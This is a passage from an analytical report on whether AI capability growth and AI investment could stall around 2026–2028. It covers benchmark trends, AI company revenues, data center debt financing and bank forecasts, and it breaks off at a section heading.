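AI capability has kept rising on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. Epoch AI scales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, released in August 2025, has 150. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI found that the top score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason this way.

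These scores show no sign of a stall. One of the first reasoning models, o1-mini, scored 136.6. A rise of 14 points a year from there would reach 166 in October 2026. That month, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which tied for first.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the speedup was real by fitting different curves to early results and checking how well each predicted later ones. Three of the four measures had accelerated. All three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, a set of coding problems that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools.

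This speedup complicates the claim that capability follows inputs. Training compute grew at much the same rate before and after September 2024, yet the index began to rise more than twice as fast. The main change was that companies began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts many tasks and is rewarded when an automatic check finds that it has succeeded. If the gains from this method ran out and the index went back to 6 points a year, AI would still improve, but at less than half its recent speed, even if compute kept growing on trend.

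Growth in time horizons has sped up similarly. They doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and have doubled every four months since, according to Wiblin, which raises annual growth from a little over threefold to eightfold. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the best model would reach a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR had already estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with five hours for a model released ten weeks before it.

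That estimate was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks METR had then. The human completion times also come from skilled people who are new to the project. Wiblin thinks someone who already knew the software might sometimes finish in a tenth of the time.

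*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's results from a new set of tasks, some far longer than earlier ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models remained weaker at work that requires judgment.

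### The jump with Claude Mythos

Anthropic keeps its own version of the capabilities index. It showed two years of steady progress, then about six months' worth of progress in three months with Claude Mythos Preview. If that pace had continued, AGI would have arrived in half the time. But Wiblin reports that progress seemed to return to its earlier rate over the next two months, even though Anthropic's staff were using Mythos heavily in their research.

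Wiblin attributes the jump to Mythos being a much larger model, rumored to be about five times the size of Anthropic's previous generation. Companies train a new largest model from scratch every year or two, when they have enough chips, and make smaller improvements to it in between. If he is right, the jump supports the scaling argument, since more inputs produced more capability, and a few months of slow progress between large training runs are poor evidence of a stall.

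Two data points from two months were limited evidence, but later evidence suggests that progress had sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's November assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A large new model could account for part of this, but METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of it.

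### Whether the gains came from costlier answers

Some critics accept that AI has improved but think the spending behind the improvement can't be sustained. Developers can get better answers from a model by using more compute on each question, which is called inference scaling. Unlike training, which is paid for once, inference scaling adds to the cost of every question. Toby Ord argued in 2025 that most of the recent gains had come from inference scaling. In January 2026 Wiblin suggested that inference scaling might explain more than half of the gains in 2025, and that AI was on course to cost more than the people it was meant to replace.

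Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, then compared costs on METR's tasks and found that even as models took on longer tasks, using AI kept costing about 3% as much as paying a person. Models now produce chains of thought hundreds or thousands of times longer than they did several years ago, mostly because people give them bigger tasks, which would also take a person longer. Wiblin withdrew much of the January argument in July and no longer expects these costs to be a significant constraint in the next few years.

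Redwood analyzed only one benchmark, and work that is harder to check might need many more attempts. Even if AI keeps costing 3% as much as human labor, longer tasks use more compute. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, AI would cost $3 for a one-hour task and $192 for a 64-hour task. The customer saves 97% either way, but the longer task uses far more of the AI company's chips. Inference could therefore still slow progress by taking chips away from training, even while AI remains much cheaper than human labor.

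Because the ratio is low, a company could also let a model think for 30 times as long about an important problem and still pay about as much as it would for a person. Wiblin expects this to produce a one-time gain, which might not be large because longer thinking brings diminishing returns.

Falling prices are another reason to doubt that costlier answers explain most of the progress, because if they did, last year's level of performance would still cost nearly as much as it did then. The price of a given level of performance is falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology ever has, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI estimated in September that it was falling about 13-fold a year.

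### The mathematics results of autumn 2026

*AI in 2030*, by Epoch AI, listed tasks on which more scaling had not yet improved performance much, with the example "autonomously prove a new substantive mathematical theorem". In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture about the unit distance problem, but in July Wiblin was still a little surprised that AI had not achieved more in mathematics.

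AI achieved far more within months. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, compared with an earlier record of four in a whole year.

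Benchmark scores rose too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, which leaves little room to measure further progress. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that the model also set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch AI's index, but that its score of 164 for software engineering was behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

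These results are strong evidence against a stall in 2026. They are also a reason not to treat a lack of progress on a task as a lasting limit. A forecaster who did so for proving new theorems in 2025 would have been wrong within about a year. But AI is easier to train on mathematics than on most work, because a computer can check many of the answers.

### Whether the rise reaches transformative AI

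AI still does much worse on open-ended work. In METR's November tests, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models could not yet automate the institute.

Wiblin describes tests of AI as a business manager that had similar results. In a simulation of a vending machine business, the best models turned $500 into about $10,000, while the simulation's makers think a good human player would make more than $60,000. An AI that ran a real café in Stockholm hired staff and dealt with Swedish bureaucracy, but the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. New cafés run by people often fail too, so the loss alone is weak evidence that the AI managed badly. Its decisions,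 such as ordering 120 eggs when the café had no way to cook them, are stronger evidence.

Models are improving at this kind of work, but Wiblin knows of no test of whether they are improving faster or more slowly than at tasks with clear answers. The difference matters a great deal for when transformative AI arrives, because if training on checkable tasks also makes models better at everything else, more of the same training might be enough to produce it. Otherwise, that training could produce models that are superhuman at programming and mathematics but cannot run a small business.

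Supporters of the scaling argument can point out that people have often named a missing ability as the obstacle to progress, and AI has then progressed anyway. In October 2025, many people thought useful agents would need a breakthrough such as continual learning, which means learning on the job. Two months later, useful agents arrived without one. But they were mostly coding agents, and coding is among the easiest work to check automatically, so their success is weaker evidence that agents will be useful in management or medicine.

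Epoch AI accepts in *AI in 2030* that the date when AI will match skilled people at every cognitive task cannot be predicted from scaling. Benchmarks may omit the work that is hardest for AI, and nobody knows how much more compute the remaining abilities need, or whether they also need new algorithms. AI could therefore improve every year until 2030 without becoming transformative, and forecasts that it would be transformative by then would be wrong even though progress had not stalled.

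## The case from revenue and investment that a stall is unlikely

The scaling argument assumes that somebody will keep paying for larger training runs. One reason to expect this, according to Wiblin, is that AI revenue has begun to fund the industry's growth. If that continues, some disappointing news would not be enough to stop the spending.

### How revenue becomes better AI

The momentum comes from a loop:

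1. A useful product brings in revenue.
2. The revenue pays for some compute directly, and it persuades investors to pay for more because they expect further revenue.
3. The company uses the money to rent or buy chips.
4. The chips let it train better models and serve more customers, which brings in more revenue.

Whether the loop can run without investors depends on two numbers:

growth factor of compute spending = revenue per dollar of compute × share of revenue spent on compute

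Anthropic disclosed its revenue per dollar of compute in the prospectus for its initial public offering. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company earned only about 70 cents per dollar of compute in the last quarter of 2025, so its revenue could not have covered its compute bill. By the second quarter of 2026, it was earning $2.08 per dollar. At that rate, spending 48% of revenue on compute keeps the compute budget level, and spending 70% raises it by 46%.

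This calculation assumes that new compute earns as much as existing compute, which will be false if customers don't want that much more AI. It also ignores the delay between ordering compute and using it. Anthropic usually books compute 12 to 18 months before it needs it (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*), so an order placed in late 2026 is based on a forecast of demand in late 2027 or early 2028. If the company orders too little, it has to buy more at a premium later, as it did in the third quarter, and if it orders too much, it pays for capacity it can't sell. Investment therefore depends on expected revenue, which can fall much faster than actual revenue.

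### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 come from its amended prospectus, which is summarized in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI has not gone public, and its figures come from two press reports, *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) and *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

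| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | Almost 50% | 47% |
| Growth from a year earlier | Almost threefold | Twelvefold |
| Operating result | Loss of $13.5 billion | Loss of $0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | Loss of about $10.9 billion | Profit of $2.5 billion |
| Latest run rate | $50 billion (end of November) | $81 billion (end of October) |

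A run rate projects recent sales over a whole year. Anthropic's adjusted result leaves out pay in shares and a charge for matching employees' donations. According to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, Anthropic's revenue is also somewhat inflated because it includes the full value of sales through cloud companies' marketplaces, rather than only the part Anthropic keeps.

Revenue on this scale is strong evidence that customers find AI useful, but it does not show that the industry can cover its costs. On the adjusted figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together lost about $8.4 billion on $27 billion of revenue. Anthropic could probably sustain itself on its current revenue, but OpenAI spends about two dollars for each dollar it takes in and depends on investors for the rest.

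Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, is more encouraging. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's margin on the computing used to serve customers rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026. PitchBook (2026) estimated a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter. The two figures probably differ because they count different costs. At either margin, Anthropic sells AI for well above the cost of running it, so serving more customers does not add to its losses. But gross margin usually excludes the cost of developing the next model, which a company must keep paying to stay competitive.

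Growth is already slowing. Up to May, Anthropic's run rate was rising at a pace that would multiply it by 85 in a year. Between May and the end of October it rose from $47 billion to $81 billion, a pace of about 3.7 times a year. That is still very fast for a company of this size, but much slower than the trend that impressed forecasters in the summer. OpenAI's run rate did not grow in the two months to the end of November, and its quarterly performance was almost 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Landymore reports that insiders blamed customers who had not increased their spending and the poor reception of GPT-6.2.

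In July, Wiblin thought the two companies were on track for a joint run rate of more than $200 billion by the end of the year. Their latest figures add up to $131 billion. If Anthropic keeps up its pace since May and OpenAI stays flat, the total at the end of December will be about $150 billion.

Two flat months at one company are weak evidence of saturation, especially when it had grown by half the quarter before. Some of the slowdown may be due to customers switching between suppliers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to models that compared badly with OpenAI's, and expected growth to pick up again.

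Investors have also begun to distinguish between Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, a record for an IPO (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Its shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, while US stock indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target. Investors still have plenty of money for AI, but a company whose growth falters can lose access to it within months.

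### Why an old chip costs more to rent

The cost of a given amount of compute has fallen by about 30% a year over the past decade. But according to Wiblin, the cost of renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose by about 50% between December 2025 and July 2026, even though much better chips were available. By July it was slightly higher than two years earlier.

The increase shows that demand for compute was growing faster than supply. It also helps buyers recover the price of their chips sooner. Suppose a chip costs $100 and rents for $40 in its first year, ignoring electricity. If the rent falls 30% a year, the owner needs almost four years to recover the price. If the rent holds steady, the owner needs two and a half years, and all rent after that is profit. Wiblin adds that many AI chips are still running at full capacity six to eight years after they were made.

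But rents don't show whether the money comes from customers or investors. A developer that uses investors' money to rent chips for a training run pushes up the price just as much as one that is serving paying customers. If investors withdrew, the demand they fund would disappear while the chips remained, and rents could fall quickly.

Expensive chips also slow AI companies down. After a 50% rise in chip rents, the same budget buys a third less compute. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on compute it had bought under short-term contracts.

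### Customers then and now

AI in the 1970s had almost nothing to sell and depended on a few government agencies for money. AI companies now earn revenue from thousands of businesses, and no official can cancel all of it. According to Tully, Anthropic alone has 11,900 business customers that each pay more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025.

The contrast with the 1980s is weaker, because expert systems also had corporate buyers. Those buyers gave up partly because the systems took so much work to maintain. Today the developer maintains the model, which removes much of that burden, but it also means that many customers have invested little of their own and could cut back quickly.

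AI companies could satisfy their customers and still leave promises unmet, because investors have paid for growth that hasn't happened yet. PitchBook calculated that a valuation of $965 billion for Anthropic required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, four to six times its current run rate. Anthropic went public at a higher valuation, about $1.5 trillion, so it could become one of the largest software businesses in the world and still disappoint its shareholders.

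### What would keep spending up if enthusiasm faded

Some spending would continue for a while because companies have signed contracts for it. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That averages more than $100 billion a year, above its current run-rate revenue. The IPO proceeds and the $146.6 billion in cash, investments and credit that Anthropic had in September could cover about half of the amount due by 2030 without any revenue.

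These commitments are less firm than the totals suggest. Tully found that about 70% of the $630 billion in Anthropic's seven main compute deals was non-cancellable, so Anthropic could in principle cancel the other $189 billion. Its contracts with SpaceX, for example, have a 90-day notice period, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Even the binding commitments depend on the buyer being able to pay.

Unlike money a company has promised, money it has already spent gives it no reason to spend more, and an argument for momentum that relies on past spending is an example of the sunk cost fallacy. But past spending can make a project cheaper to finish. Suppose a data center costs $100 million in total. Chips and other equipment make up around 80% of the cost, according to Tully, so when the building is ready the company has spent about $20 million and needs another $80 million. If it now expects the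 site to earn $90 million over its life, it should finish, although it would never have started on that forecast, but if it expects only $70 million, it should stop.

Most of a site's cost comes at the end, so owners would likely finish half-built sites after a mild disappointment but could abandon them after a severe one. Once the chips are installed, the owner will keep running them as long as they earn more than their electricity and upkeep cost. That preserves the existing compute but doesn't generate sales of new chips. Past spending also doesn't justify starting another site. If expectations fell, signed contracts and unfinished buildings would probably delay a drop in investment by a year or two rather than prevent it.

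Rivalry could last longer, because it gives companies a reason to begin new projects. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that its core plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its competitors if it fails. A company that believes this will be very reluctant to cut back alone. But companies also need money to spend, as OpenAI's fundraising shows. If they all lost their funding at once, none would fall behind by cutting back. Competition also lowers prices. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

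Rivalry between countries also supported AI in the 1980s, but governments seem unlikely to be able to do the same now. JPMorgan expects hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, to spend $650 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to *What bubble?* (Estrada, 2026). Governments would need to spend $325 billion a year to replace half of that.

### Grunewald's 5% estimate

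In 2023 William Eden argued in a Twitter thread that another AI winter was coming. Erich Grunewald, an AI governance researcher, replied with an essay that put the chance of one by 2030 at 5%. He counted any fall of at least 50% in yearly global AI investment as a winter.

Eden thought that improvements in chips were running out, that few valuable jobs could tolerate a 1% error rate, and that a chatbot query cost three to five times as much as a Google search. Grunewald replied that chips were getting cheaper fast enough to close that gap in three to six years, and that errors do little harm in many complex tasks. Self-driving cars had fallen far short of expectations, but their developers still raised more than $12 billion in 2021, above their average for the previous decade. Disappointment might therefore make AI investment level off rather than collapse. Grunewald thought a winter would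 most likely come if AI stopped becoming more useful, though regulation, a spectacular accident, a war between great powers or an extreme recession could also cause one.

For comparison, the essay lists four past falls:

| Measure | Period | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate investment in AI | 2014 to 2015 | 49% |
| Investment in solar energy | 2011 to 2013 | 24% |
| Venture and private investment in crypto companies | 2018 to 2019 | 48% |
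| Share prices of British railways | 1845 to 1850 | About 60% |

None of the three falls in investment reaches 50%, and the railway figure measures share prices, which can drop without construction dropping as much. This is only weak support for a low estimate, because two of the falls miss the threshold by just one or two percentage points, and a slightly lower threshold would have reversed the result. The list also cannot show how often such falls occur, since it leaves out all the industries and years in which investment held up.

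A 5% chance over about seven years is roughly 0.7% a year, or one such fall every 140 years. That is hard to reconcile with the 49% fall in AI's own corporate investment only eight years before Grunewald wrote, though the sector was small then and a few large deals could move the total. Nobody remembers 2015 as an AI winter, but that is an objection to the definition. Grunewald agreed that the definition was broad, because investment could halve without the result much resembling a winter, and transformative AI might still arrive within five years. The record supports a probability above 5% for the event as defined. The low figure is easier to defend for a long collapse like the one that followed expert systems.

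The essay centered on whether AI would become useful enough to make money. In 2023, Grunewald expected products like ChatGPT to be profitable within a year or two. That was too optimistic about OpenAI, but the company's revenue has grown far more than it hoped. It reportedly expected $200 million in 2023, and took in 50 times as much in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Almost four of the seven years have also passed without a winter. If the yearly risk had stayed at 0.7%, the chance of a winter in the remaining years would be about 2%.

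The risk has probably changed, because investment has grown so quickly that halving it would only return it to a recent level. JPMorgan expects hyperscalers' capital expenditure to exceed $1.1 trillion in 2027. If it reached that level and then halved, it would be $550 billion, only about 15% less than in 2026. Reversing little more than one year of growth would therefore count as a winter by Grunewald's definition, even with companies still spending over $500 billion a year.

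## The case that funding will contract

AI revenue does not yet cover the cost of the data centers and chips the industry is buying. Hyperscalers cover much of the gap with money from older businesses such as advertising, and lenders cover a growing share. The case for a contraction is that AI revenue will grow too slowly to repay those lenders, who will stop lending once they expect this. Some lenders pulled back in autumn 2026. Most banks and research firms expect spending to grow more slowly by 2028, and one expects a small fall, but none of their forecasts comes near the 50% drop that defines an AI winter.

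### Who pays for the data centers

Morgan Stanley estimated that the world would spend about $2.9 trillion on data centers from 2025 to 2028, and that hyperscalers' cash flow would cover half of it (Milmo, *‘We could hit a wall’*). *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) gives the bank's breakdown of the debt.

| Source of money | Amount, 2025 to 2028 | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' cash flow | About $1.45 trillion | Companies spend profits from their existing businesses |
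| Private credit | About $800 billion | Investment funds lend directly to a company or project, without a bank or a public bond sale |
| Corporate bonds | About $200 billion | Investors lend to a company. Bonds are investment-grade if rating firms think default is unlikely, and high-yield ("junk") if they see a larger risk |
| Structured finance | About $150 billion | A separate legal entity collects data center rents and passes them on to the investors who hold its securities |

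The remaining $300 billion or so is equity from outside investors.

Borrowing has already outgrown these estimates. JPMorgan expects AI companies to sell $368 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2026 and $450 billion in 2027, according to *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (文, 2026). It also expects them to raise $65 billion in high-yield debt and $25 billion to $35 billion from securitized products in 2027. For 2027 to 2031, JPMorgan estimates that new data centers will cost $7 trillion and that $2.9 trillion of equity will be available, most of it from companies' own cash flow. That leaves about $4.1 trillion to borrow, almost 60% of the total.

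The debt is also concentrated in the buildings. In Van Nieuwerburgh's example, a 200-megawatt campus costs $8.2 billion, with $5.6 billion spent on computing equipment and $2.6 billion on the building and its power supply. Hyperscalers tend to buy the equipment with their own money, while loans often cover 70% to 80% of the cost of the building and power supply. If a loan covers 75% of a building's value, a 25% fall in that value wipes out the owners' stake.

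Hyperion, a data center that Meta is building in Louisiana, has even more debt. *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026) describes the deal. Meta owns 20% of the venture, and funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80%. Debt of about $27 billion covers around 90% of the project's value. The venture takes in $1.12 for every dollar due in debt payments, so an 11% fall in its income would leave it unable to pay in full. Meta's leases can run until 2049, but Meta can end them every four years. If it leaves and the site sells for less than an agreed minimum, Meta has to make up the difference. The lenders therefore rely on Meta's finances at least as much as on the value of the data center.

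### How a shortfall would spread

Neoclouds would probably be the first to run into trouble, because they owe money for longer than their customers have promised to pay them. CoreWeave, one of the largest, leases data centers for 15 years or more but rents out the computing power for shorter terms, according to a New York Times account summarized by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One of its loans runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it. CoreWeave also got about two-thirds of its 2025 revenue from one customer, Microsoft.

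Suppose an AI company planned for its revenue to double in a year, but revenue grows by only 30%. The company stops ordering more computing power and lets some contracts lapse. Its neocloud still owes rent and interest, so it cuts prices to find other customers, which pushes down rental prices for every owner of similar chips. The chips are now worth less as collateral, so lenders charge more or refuse to refinance. Neoclouds that can't borrow stop ordering chips, so sales fall at Nvidia and its suppliers. Investors then become less willing to fund AI companies that lose money, and those companies have to cut back on training.

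But lower rents would help some developers. Chips keep working after their owner goes bankrupt, and a developer with plenty of cash could rent them cheaply. A wave of neocloud failures might therefore stop much new construction while giving the strongest AI companies more computing power for a year or two.

Losses can also spread without anyone missing a payment. After the rating firm S&P gave Meta a negative outlook, the debt behind Hyperion and a Meta site in Texas got one too. The two projects have separate financing, but both depend on Meta. Chicago Booth points out that an investor who holds technology shares, private credit funds and real estate debt might feel diversified, although all three could lose value if demand for AI fell. In October, worries about CoreWeave's debt also brought down the shares of Oracle and other neoclouds (Deutscher, 2026, *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop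 on CoreWeave debt concerns*).

Nvidia has promised to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until 2032. This protects CoreWeave's lenders against a problem at CoreWeave alone. In a general downturn, though, Nvidia would have to pay for idle chips just as its own sales were falling.

Even a construction delay could start a contraction in funding. Anthropic can walk away from a $45 billion deal with the neocloud Nscale if a large project in West Virginia falls behind schedule, according to Parekh. In August, Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips online, compared with almost 500,000 planned. SB Energy, a developer that SoftBank controls, has $430 billion of contracted future revenue, mostly from OpenAI. It hasn't yet completed a data center, and it needs $174 billion to build what it has promised.

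### How much revenue the chips have to earn

Whether lenders have reason to worry depends on what the chips earn before they wear out or become obsolete. The cash that a purchase has to bring in each year is:

yearly cash = price × r ÷ [1 − (1 + r)^−n]

Here r is the yearly return investors want and n is the life of the chips in years. Suppose companies spend $600 billion on chips in one year, investors want a 10% return, and a third of revenue goes on electricity, staff and other running costs.

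| Chip life | Yearly cash to recover the price only | Yearly cash with a 10% return | Yearly revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $200 billion | $241 billion | $362 billion |
| 5 years | $120 billion | $158 billion | $237 billion |
| 7 years | $86 billion | $123 billion | $185 billion |

These figures cover a single year's purchases. If companies spend $600 billion every year, by the third year they need annual revenue of $1.09 trillion with three-year chips, $712 billion with five-year chips, or $555 billion with seven-year chips. A longer chip life mostly gives companies more time to increase their revenue. Once old chips retire as fast as new ones arrive, the annual revenue needed is between $1.1 trillion and $1.3 trillion in all three cases, because longer-lived chips each need to bring in less per year but more of them are in use at once.

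The calculation overstates the revenue needed in one respect, because it treats all of the money as spent on chips. If a third goes to buildings and power equipment that last 20 years, and the chips last five, the revenue needed falls from $237 billion to about $194 billion.

Nobody knows how long AI chips will remain useful. Faster chips displace older ones every two or three years, according to Chicago Booth, but many older chips have stayed in full use for six years or more because computing power has been scarce. If supply overtook demand, customers would choose the newer chips and the older ones would lose their value sooner. A five-year loan on a chip could therefore look safe during the boom but prove too long in a downturn.

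OpenAI and Anthropic have a combined run rate of $131 billion, less than any figure in the last column. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because hyperscalers also use their chips for search, advertising and ordinary cloud services. Vicky Redwood of the research firm Capital Economics counted only AI revenue from outside customers. She found that this revenue must grow tenfold by 2030 to justify the spending, according to 新浪财经's *凯投宏观：AI投资明年将放缓，2028年恐下滑10%* (2026). That is about 78% a year for four years. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently grown faster than that, but from a much smaller base.

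Redwood thinks tenfold growth is possible, but only if AI disrupts existing businesses and replaces workers far faster than it has so far. David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, wrote in 2025 that "nothing short of AGI" would justify the investments planned for the next decade. The technology analyst Benedict Evans disagrees, arguing that changes to advertising, search and software are a huge opportunity by themselves. If Cahn and Redwood are right, a winter is most likely in scenarios where transformative AI would have taken a long time even without one. Investors who expected an economic transformation by 2030 would lose money if it took until 2040, and they might stop investing well before then.

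The research firm Gartner expects AI providers to spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn no more than $3.6 trillion in related revenue (Mills, 2026, *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects*). Comparing the two totals is misleading, because equipment bought in 2029 will earn most of its revenue after 2030. If the spending were spread evenly over five years and the equipment lasted five years, depreciation through 2030 would be half the total cost, or $3.5 trillion. Even $3.6 trillion in revenue would then leave only $100 billion for electricity and profit.

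Mills also quotes Ioannis Antonoglou, a co-founder of Reflection AI, who thinks businesses may need "a decade or two decades" to redesign their operations around AI. Most of today's chips will have worn out by then.

### The strain of autumn 2026

Companies issued $113 billion of AI-related debt worldwide in June 2026 and $23 billion in September, according to Financial Times figures that Mills cites. Demand had already weakened by July, when investors bid for less than twice as many bonds as were on offer, down from almost five times as many in February (Masoni, 2026, *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*). Monthly totals depend heavily on when a few large companies borrow, so the fall from June to September probably exaggerates how far lending had contracted.

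In October, the Financial Times article *America's $10tn AI infrastructure boom is starting to fray* described project delays and shaky investor confidence. A data center executive told the newspaper that financing a data center had become "much harder". The New York Times article *Weak Links Start to Show in A.I. Borrowing* focused on weaker borrowers. It reported that CoreWeave had $72 billion in liabilities and that its bond prices implied a more than 60% chance that it would miss its obligations. The true probability is probably lower, because bond buyers also demand compensation for bearing risk.

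The yield on some of CoreWeave's bonds passed 15%. A bond's yield is the return that a new buyer would earn at the current price, so it rises when the price falls, but CoreWeave does not have to pay more on bonds it has already sold. About 96% of its debt has an interest rate of around 7% because most of its customers have good credit ratings, according to *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). Borrowing another $1 billion without such customers behind it would cost about $150 million a year in interest, compared with $70 million at the old rate. This would at least make it hard for CoreWeave to expand. In *Is CoreWeave’s Very Bad Week the Beginning of the End* (2026), which puts the yield above 16%, the economist Dean Baker doubts that neoclouds have a viable business at such rates.

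Other borrowers had trouble too. About $18 billion of bank loans for an Oracle data center campus fell to distressed prices, and the neocloud Firmus shelved an IPO that would have valued it at more than $30 billion. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, confirmed that the bank was tightening credit.

The strongest companies could still raise money. In one week in late October, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, SpaceX closed $40 billion of debt financing, and Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion in equity, according to Ma's *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (2026). 金融界's *小摩：AI资本开支持续扩张 科技企业今年发债规模或达5400亿美元* (2026) reports that the extra interest investors wanted from some hyperscalers had risen by only about 0.15 percentage points when an unusually large supply of bonds reached the market in June and July.

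These events look more like lenders separating strong borrowers from weak ones than a general collapse. But hyperscalers are affected too. Alphabet's cash flow became more negative in the third quarter, and its shares fell about 12% on their worst day on record. Between June and mid-November, companies that supply the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion in stock market value, according to Schmedders.

### What banks and analysts expect

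Forecasters mostly agree that growth will slow sharply in 2028, though they count different kinds of spending. The figures below for UBS come from Masoni, for Capital Economics from 新浪财经, for JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs from 文, and for Bloomberg Intelligence from 何 (2026), *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成 AI資料中心擴建腳步放緩*.

| Forecaster | What it counts | 2027 | 2028 | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
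| UBS | Hyperscalers | Up 25% | Up 6% | Slower growth |
| Morgan Stanley | Cloud companies | No figure | Up 12% | Slower growth |
| Goldman Sachs | Hyperscalers | Up 50%, to $1.2 trillion | No figure | Continued growth |
| JPMorgan | All AI capital expenditure | Almost doubles, to $1.4 trillion | Quarterly spending nearly flat from early in the year | Growth, then a plateau |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Hyperscalers and neoclouds | Up about 40% | Up 7% to 9% | Slower growth |
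| Capital Economics | AI investment | Slower growth than in 2026 | Down about 10% | Fall |

Only Capital Economics predicts a fall. If hyperscalers spend $1 trillion in 2027, a 10% fall would bring their spending to $900 billion in 2028, still more than the about $800 billion they are spending in 2026. An AI winter would cut their spending to $500 billion.

Annual spending could still rise if quarterly spending goes flat, as JPMorgan describes. Suppose quarterly spending in 2027 is $290 billion, $330 billion, $370 billion and $410 billion, which adds up to $1.4 trillion. If it then stays at $410 billion a quarter, the total for 2028 is $1.64 trillion, 17% higher. Chip suppliers' sales, however, would stop rising after years of rapid growth.

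In December, Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast of neoclouds' total spending through 2030 by about 40%, from $1.27 trillion to $754.8 billion, because construction had become harder, as had getting financing and permits. Neoclouds' actual spending could still rise. Spread over five years, the cut is about $100 billion a year, or a tenth of the $1 trillion that hyperscalers might spend in 2027. It made much smaller cuts to its forecasts of hyperscalers' data center spending, lowering them by 11% for Microsoft and 2% for Amazon.

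Earlier forecasts of a slowdown have tended to come too soon. In July, UBS expected hyperscalers to spend $673 billion in 2026, and 25% growth would have brought that to about $841 billion in 2027. By late October, projections were nearly $800 billion for 2026 and $1 trillion for 2027, according to Ma, although the two sets of figures may not cover exactly the same companies.

All of these are central forecasts, and an analyst who expects 12% growth may still see some risk of a crash. Morgan Stanley's estimate of who pays for the spending roughly indicates what a crash would take. If hyperscalers' cash flow covers half of all spending, the total would halve if outside money disappeared completely while hyperscalers kept spending. It would also halve if outside money fell by 80%, as debt issuance did between June and September, and hyperscalers cut their own spending by 20%. A few bad months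 for neoclouds would not cause a fall that large, but a year of closed debt markets and nervous shareholders could.

### Whether a pause could prolong the boom

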